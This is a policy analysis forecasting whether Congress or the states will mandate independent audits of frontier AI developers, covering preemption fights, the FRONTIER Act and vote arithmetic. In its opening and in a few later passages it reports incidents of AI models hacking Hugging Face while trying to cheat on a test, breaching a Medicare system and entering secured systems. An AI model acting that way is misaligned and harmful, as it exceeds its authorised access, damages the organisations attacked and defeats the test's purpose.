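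The independent investigation and Hugging Face's own account leave little doubt that the attack was real, though the sceptics have a point about how OpenAI benefited from the story. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, concluded in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the attack should be a wake-up call, while stressing that OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards for the test and that the models were only trying to cheat.

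The process from incident to oversight stalled when lawmakers had to choose a proposal. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, called for mandatory independent testing soon after OpenAI's announcement. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, asked instead why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, also describes a split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, argued that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, according to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*. In December, AP reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on the core ideas for a final law.

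So Kingdon's policy window opened, but advocates brought several proposals at once, and the White House offered the quickest one. The accord's clause on hacking reflects the breaches, and the accord resembles the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island, when companies set up their own inspection body within nine months. Unlike the accord, though, the nuclear arrangement includes inspections of members' plants and is backed by a public regulator.

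The accord made federal oversight legislation less likely but did not rule it out. New disclosures kept the subject in the news through the autumn, and the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and new state laws were adding pressure. If Congress passes an oversight law in 2027, the breaches, the elections and the states will all have contributed, and nobody will be able to say with confidence that the law would have failed without the breaches.

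### What a worse incident would probably do

Whether an incident leads to oversight would depend heavily on who is harmed and how. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* argues that much of the public saw the July attack as one AI company's problem with another. An attack that closed an airport or a hospital would have affected people who had never heard of either company. National Law Review forecasts that Congress may not pass comprehensive legislation unless a major AI incident occurs.

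In three of the eight historical cases (thalidomide, Enron and the 737 MAX), Congress passed a law creating or strengthening outside oversight within about two years. That suggests a roughly 40 percent chance that Congress would require at least level 2 oversight within two years of an AI incident at threshold B. The chance may be lower because the table has selection bias and the president might veto a bill. It may be higher because Congress already has several bills and could copy a working text from Illinois. The chance should also depend on the cause of the incident. It might be 50 percent or more if a developer's own agent disabled a hospital network, but perhaps 25 percent if criminals did so with a downloaded model, because auditing the developer might not have prevented the attack.

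A law took 3 to 21 months in those three cases, so an incident in the second half of 2028 would probably come too late to produce one by the end of that year. The executive branch could act much sooner. In June it used export controls to take two models out of service within days. It could do the same after a disaster without letting any independent examiner into the company.

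## What have the fights over preempting state AI laws decided?

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress has overridden a state frontier AI law. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and two House proposals, but the California, New York and Illinois laws still stand. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state laws and replacing them with almost nothing. The main House proposals of 2026 would also block state laws, but they would require outsiders to examine frontier developers.

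### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The clause exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary fraud statutes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes it as replacing AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing".

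Republican leaders used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. The bill added $500 million to a federal programme that pays states to extend high-speed internet, and a state that wanted a share had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also put the programme's existing $42 billion at risk.

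Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected for a different reason. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's names, voices and likenesses. But a state law would keep its exception only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which could have undone much of the protection. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium, arguing that states should be free to protect their residents.

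Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed. Blackburn objected to preemption without federal protections and might have accepted it with them, so her reason is more useful for a forecast than the vote count. By 2026 Senate Republicans were pressing for a national framework that would override state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

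The vote left states free to require independent oversight of frontier AI. Governors signed all three state frontier laws after it. The House's clause would have barred states from enforcing any of these laws, including Illinois's audit requirement, until 2035.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left preemption out of the final text in early December.

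On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, and the order did not overturn any, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* points out. It told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several other ways, set out in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- The Attorney General was to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
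- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to some of their broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.
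- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing, but only from the draft law. The task force may still sue over them.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department missed its deadline. That also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, whose own 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list.

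The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers when other people misuse their models. States could keep enforcing general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update. Requiring audits of how companies test their models before release would probably count as regulating development, so a law based on the framework could have cancelled the Illinois audits.

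On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under its reasoning, federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the FTC's theory would do little to block state laws requiring audits of frontier AI, because it concerns laws that affect what a model tells its users, and an audit law doesn't require a company to change its model's answers.

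### What the pressure achieved without a statute

The clearest result was in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

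The setback may be temporary. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, and Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. Voters weigh many issues in a primary, so the result doesn't show that they were rewarding his AI bill, but the White House's opposition evidently did not end his career. His 2026 bill would have required disclosure but not an audit, so it would not have established independent oversight even if it had passed.

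In 2024, Colorado passed an AI Act meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built mainly around notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department's suit probably added to the pressure, but Colorado might well have weakened the law anyway, because it had been unpopular with businesses since it passed and Polis had voiced doubts when he signed it.

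Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills in their 2026 session because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState. They did so even though the Commerce Department had not published its list.

Pressure against state AI laws failed in the states that matter most for this forecast. Illinois legislators passed their audit law five months after the executive order, and California enacted its registry of AI auditors in September. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal threats seem to work best on lawmakers who already doubt a bill or belong to the president's party.

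The courts have settled little so far. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it unclear whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress wrote a law.

Two Supreme Court cases about pork sold in California suggest why the task force may struggle. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a state rule because Congress had expressly barred states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), no federal statute stood in the way, and the Court let California set conditions on pork from other states even though farmers elsewhere had to change their practices. State AI laws currently resemble the second case. The task force could still argue that forcing companies to publish safety information violates their freedom of speech, and that argument is probably the more serious threat to disclosure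 and audit laws.

### The three-year freeze

Jung argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three federal branches involved. The first serious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan attributed her interest to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

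The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept regular examination by licensed verifiers. A document from Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as ones the bill would "federalize", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have helped enforce the new federal standards.

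The main argument was over which other state laws the draft would override. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *Harris*. In that case, the justices treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots talk to children might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material.

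The draft lost support because of this breadth. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would replace the minimum standards set by existing state laws with a federal maximum.

Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best framework anyone had proposed, but thought the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting that replaced only state rules on the same subjects, and he thought most AI safety advocates would at least have stopped opposing the bill if it had made that change.

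### Section 9(b) and the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, comes close to that exchange. Section 9(b) of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said this matches preemption to the functions the federal government would take over. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws.

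Nat Purser, who had doubts about the June draft, praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a comment carried by Capitol Releases. But the July bill is harsher on the states in one respect, because Section 9(b) has no end date, while the June freeze would have ended after three years.

The bill doesn't define "new", so a court might have to decide whether Illinois's audit duty counts as new. Illinois could argue that it doesn't, because the governor signed it into law 17 days before the bill was introduced. A developer could make what seems a better argument, that the bill forbids states to enforce such laws as well as adopt them, which would make little sense if it spared every law already on the books.

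The bill would bar states from requiring reports of incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duties it creates would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a result, neither the states nor the bill would require incident reports from developers of smaller models.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Politico also reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

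A federal floor needs a test for which of two laws is more protective, and the answer won't always be obvious. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The July bill requires a yearly compliance audit if a developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Each law would cover some developers that the other misses. Only the Illinois rule would apply to a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over that period, while only the federal rule would apply to one with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in spending. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing the laws one duty at a time, or by letting developers satisfy both with a single audit.

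### One national rule

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. According to the executive order, start-ups find it hardest to comply with 50 sets of rules, and some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so we can learn very little from it about the cost of auditing a handful of very large developers.

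Matt Schruers, the association's president, gave a better example of conflicting rules at a panel on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Frontier developers don't yet face such conflicts, because the three state frontier laws are nearly identical apart from the Illinois audits. But they could if several states wrote different audit rules.

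The best argument for a national rule on independent oversight is that the federal government could handle oversight better than the states. Bullock points out that the Illinois law gives state officials no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, while the Commerce Department has long experience writing technical rules. This strongly supports a federal audit law but gives weaker support to preemption, since Congress could create a federal system without overriding state laws.

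### States as the only ones acting

People who defend state laws mainly point to Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law. Fiefia described states as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give federal lawmakers something to build on. This has already happened. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53.

States can also respond sooner when the technology changes. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Bullock worried most that the June draft would block laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. If Congress then failed to update its own law, the country would still have rules written for 2026 models.

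The two sides disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general. Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, said that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard, with courts resolving any direct conflicts. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim. All three might accept a federal audit law that replaced state audits, if it were at least as strict. They would probably disagree about whether states could later add stricter requirements.

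### Could preemption cancel the Illinois audits?

The table shows how the bargain offered in Congress has changed.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Outside examination in return | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI | 10 years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most laws specific to AI, with exceptions | 5 years | None | Collapsed within about a day |
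| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | 3 years | Licensed verifiers | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | In committee |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws | Not yet clear | Audits, including of AI that helps build AI | Full text not released |

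Congress seems unlikely to pass a law canceling the Illinois audits without replacing them, and the chance that it does so by the end of 2028 is probably about 3 percent. It refused to do something similar while Republicans controlled both chambers, and from January Democrats will control them by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A court is somewhat more likely to block the audits, with a chance of perhaps 5 to 10 percent, because no court has yet considered whether making a company publish an audit summary violates its freedom of speech.

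Illinois is more likely to lose its audits through a law like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would replace them with federal audits. Audits could still be delayed, because Section 9(b) has no starting date of its own and would apply to the states as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor.

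If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and "new" were read broadly, state disclosure duties could lapse that day, and developers might go a year without a binding duty to publish a safety framework. The Illinois audit requirement, due to start in January 2028, would never take effect. A developer could wait until July 2028 to hire its federal auditor, so the first audit might not be finished until 2029. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

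The delay could matter to Omar, who waits for a finished audit, but it wouldn't matter to Ruth, who counts a law once it is signed. A forecaster who requires level 3 or 4 should see the July bill as a gain even if it preempts state laws, because its licensed verifiers and emergency orders go beyond anything the states have enacted.

The November rewrite would protect the state audits but may make a federal law harder to pass. Before the rewrite, Democrats could offer Republicans and the industry a single national rule in exchange for mandatory audits. If federal law sets only minimum standards, developers would face new federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. Republicans would then have less reason to support the bill. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, as well as the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

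New state laws could bring Republicans back to the negotiations. Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. If several of those states copied the Illinois audits but changed the details, developers would face the conflicting requirements the industry has long warned about and would find a single federal audit more attractive. A federal bargain is therefore more likely in late 2027 or 2028, after another round of state legislation, than in the first months of the new Congress.

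## Could the Congress that meets in January 2027 pass an oversight law?

Congress could pass an oversight law, but it probably won't by the end of 2028. Several leading proposals would require outside examinations of frontier developers or let the government block a model. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, but they will need the votes of four Republican senators to pass most bills, and President Trump can veto any that pass. The chance that Congress enacts at least level 2 oversight by the end of 2028 is about 20 percent.

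Every bill now before Congress expires when the new Congress meets, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act is still the best guide to what a law might contain, because it is the most detailed bipartisan proposal.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July text of the bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, places heavier duties on bigger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would probably all meet both thresholds.

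The federal bill's compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one. Illinois gives the auditor access to "materials", and the federal bill adds the developer's staff and computer systems, so an auditor under the bill would have a better claim to test a model as well as read about it.

The verifier's work would run in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safety measures are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally.
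2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion of those fixes.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Commerce Department a summary with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

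The verifier's standard could be hard to apply. Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and the bill includes no method for making that comparison. The department would have to approve each verifier's methods, so much would depend on the officials in charge.

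Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, many firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep verifiers careful instead.

A developer that broke the audit or verification rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation. Skipping an audit for 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation.

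### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include theft of model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control of a model. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The rule might have sped up OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach, which came well over 72 hours after the company found it. But the 72 hours begin only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that never searched its records would have nothing to report. The reports would also be confidential, and the bill doesn't require a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to warn that organisation.

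Section 8 contains the level 4 power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The section has no starting date, so the power would apparently exist from the day the bill became law. A case might go like this:

- **1 March:** A verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
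- **6 March:** The Secretary serves a provisional order. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
- **16 March:** The developer's time to request a hearing runs out. If it has asked for one, the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
- **20 April:** The provisional order lapses, unless it has already ended or the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.

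A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

However, the Secretary would not have to act on a verifier's warning. The president can fire the Secretary at will, so a president who disliked intervention could keep the Secretary from using the power.

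The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration would then probably need a different reason to repeat its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Developers may welcome that limit because they would get a hearing and a deadline, but the White House has less reason to like it.

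Another provision could weaken the law over time. The Commerce Department could raise but not lower the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, the law wouldn't cover those models until Congress amended it.

### How the other proposals compare

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles but no bill. According to National Law Review, they call for enforceable safety standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before a model's release, and mandatory incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that developers would have to report dangerous cyber capabilities, unsafe self-improvement, and loss of control over agents.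 An audit before release could catch a problem that the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit might not find until months after release.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. As reported, the blocking power covers releases, while most of the 2026 breaches happened during companies' own tests.

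Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A dangerous model could therefore be released because the agency had too few staff to review it in time.

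The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This might limit the damage from a disaster, but the act would not provide for an examiner who might prevent one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes furthest. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring list some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. AI agents have already entered secured systems, so the ban could affect models close to today's, depending on how many criteria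 a model must meet.

| Proposal | Outside examination | Power to block a model | Oversight level | Form in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | 2, 3 and 4 | House bill |
| Cantwell's principles | Independent audits before release | Depends on how the standards are enforced | 2 or 3, depending on who approves the auditors | Principles only |
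| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Disputed | The government, before release | 4, and 3 if government testing is compulsory | Unpublished draft |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, before release | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline | 3 and 4 | House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Secretary of Homeland Security, after certain incidents | 4 | House bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Left to a future agency | Congress itself bans release and pauses development | 4 | Bills in both chambers |

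### How many votes a law would need

The House will probably have 260 Democrats and 175 Republicans, and the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. Democrats reached 260 House seats on 3 December, when a recount confirmed that they had won a Minnesota district by just over 300 votes, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favourites in both.

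| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None; Democrats can lose 42 of their own |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 of 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |

The second step exists because of the filibuster. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a minority of senators can prevent a final vote. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make data centres pay for the power grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote, three votes short of ending debate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). From January, Republicans will be able to block Democratic bills in the same way.

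Supporters would need one more Republican vote for every Democratic senator who votes no. If five Democrats rejected an audit law as too weak or too strict, supporters would need nine Republicans. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but this would achieve little because the president could still veto the bill.

An override looks very unlikely for a bill that is only about AI. It would need votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans, and members often support a bill until a president from their own party vetoes it. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a bill for a Colorado water project, which it had passed without opposition. An oversight law therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature or a place in a bill that he can't easily veto.

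### What the defence bill shows

Some bills are hard to block because Congress needs to pass them to fund the government or set military policy. Members often attach unrelated measures to these "must-pass" bills. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for about half a century, and the president can't reject one part of a bill and sign the rest. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

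The outgoing Congress is using this year's bill to restrict exports of AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees approved three measures for the final text in early December. The measures would limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require the government to make companies track chips sent abroad. None would place an outside examiner at a frontier AI developer.

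Their history is encouraging for supporters of oversight, though. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill. In November 2026 members of both parties demanded tighter controls, when they had several bills ready and the defence bill was almost finished. An AI incident in the autumn of 2027 or 2028 could create similar demand for an audit law.

But a frontier AI bill would be harder to attach. Chip exports to China already fall within national security policy, and even Trump has said he opposes selling China the most advanced chips. A yearly audit of American companies has a weaker connection to defence. House and Senate negotiators also usually remove provisions that a key committee leader opposes. The American AI Security Act would probably fit best, since it relies on the NSA.

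The outgoing Congress has also shown that it can pass large bipartisan laws. In the first week of December it approved a bill to speed up permits for energy and other federal projects, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Fresh off reelection, Jeff Hurd wants results for district, answers from Nvidia* (2026). Both parties wanted faster permits, for renewable energy as well as for oil and gas. An AI law would also need to give each party something it wants.

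### How often such laws pass

About 2 percent of the bills introduced in the two Congresses from 2021 to 2024 became law. That figure understates the chances of an oversight law, because Congress often copies one bill's text into another, and any of several proposals could provide the oversight that forecasters are asking about.

Congress often passes major laws under divided government. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress passed almost as many major laws when the president's party did not control both chambers as when it did. But in *Stalemate* (2003), Sarah Binder measured the share of important issues on the public agenda that ended without a law, and found that it was higher under divided government.

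The closest precedent is the Congress of 2007–08, which met after Democrats won both chambers in George W. Bush's second term. After a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Bush signed a law in August 2008 that requires independent laboratories to test children's products. Two weeks earlier, he had signed a law that created a new regulator for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

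Since 1969, Democrats have held both chambers under a Republican president in eight Congresses, and all eight passed at least one major regulatory law. But the odds for any single subject are much lower. The 2007–08 Congress, for example, considered limits on greenhouse gases, but a Senate filibuster blocked the bill.

### The case for a deal

Some Republicans already support strong federal powers over AI. Cruz led the 2025 attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but a year later he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model. The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Jay Obernolte introduced it in July and 11 by mid-November. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of its leaders is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (Lau and colleagues). The caucus aims, among other things, to help write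 AI bills.

Losing at least 45 House seats in the election also gives Republicans a reason to reconsider. National Law Review suggests that such a poor result could soften resistance in Congress and the White House. However, the Republicans who lost competitive seats were probably among those most willing to work with Democrats. Those who remain will tend to represent safer districts, where they worry more about a primary challenge than about losing to a Democrat.

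Leading developers have asked for national rules of some kind, so a Republican could vote for an audit law without opposing the whole industry. Trump has also accepted binding rules for technology companies. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

A deal would probably combine oversight with measures Republicans want. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers subjects including child safety, electricity prices and censorship. Democrats could offer some of those measures and limited preemption in exchange for audits and a blocking power. The clause that stops presidents from improvising restrictions on models might also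 attract developers' support.

### The case against a deal

Trump's opposition matters most. His June executive order on testing says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. He prefers companies to police themselves, and the White House accord lets him claim that they already do. He might accept a bill that requires audits like those in the accord, but giving an agency power over releases would contradict what he has said.

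Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want safety standards and audits, some want AI companies to need a federal charter like the ones banks need, and others want a right to sue developers. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and says AI development should be treated as a national emergency. Members who agree with him might see yearly audits as permission to continue developing AI. But a credible push for a ban could make audits look moderate to Republicans.

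Committee leaders are also competing for control of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint panel of both chambers, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Van Hollen then lost the 1 December vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he wants a new panel. Such a panel could combine separate bills into one proposal, but it might spend much of 2027 settling its powers and hiring staff.

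Democrats also have other priorities ahead of AI. Their plan for their first 100 days begins with living costs, Medicaid, health insurance subsidies and investigations of the Trump administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Investigations of Nvidia and AI companies could turn up evidence that helps a bill, but they need the same staff and hearing time as the bill. They could also make oversight look like a partisan attack on the president.

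By early 2028, with the presidential campaign under way, many Democrats may prefer to wait for a Democratic president who would sign a stronger law, and Republicans may not want to give Democrats a victory. National Law Review rates bipartisan measures on children's safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass.

### A rough estimate

If no incident at threshold B occurs, the House has perhaps a 70 percent chance of passing a bill with at least level 2 oversight. If it does, the chance that 60 senators agree to some version is about 40 percent. A bill that got that far would have support from several Republicans, so the chance that Trump signs it, or accepts it inside a must-pass bill, is about 50 percent. Multiplying these gives 14 percent. The possibility of a serious incident raises the total to about 20 percent.

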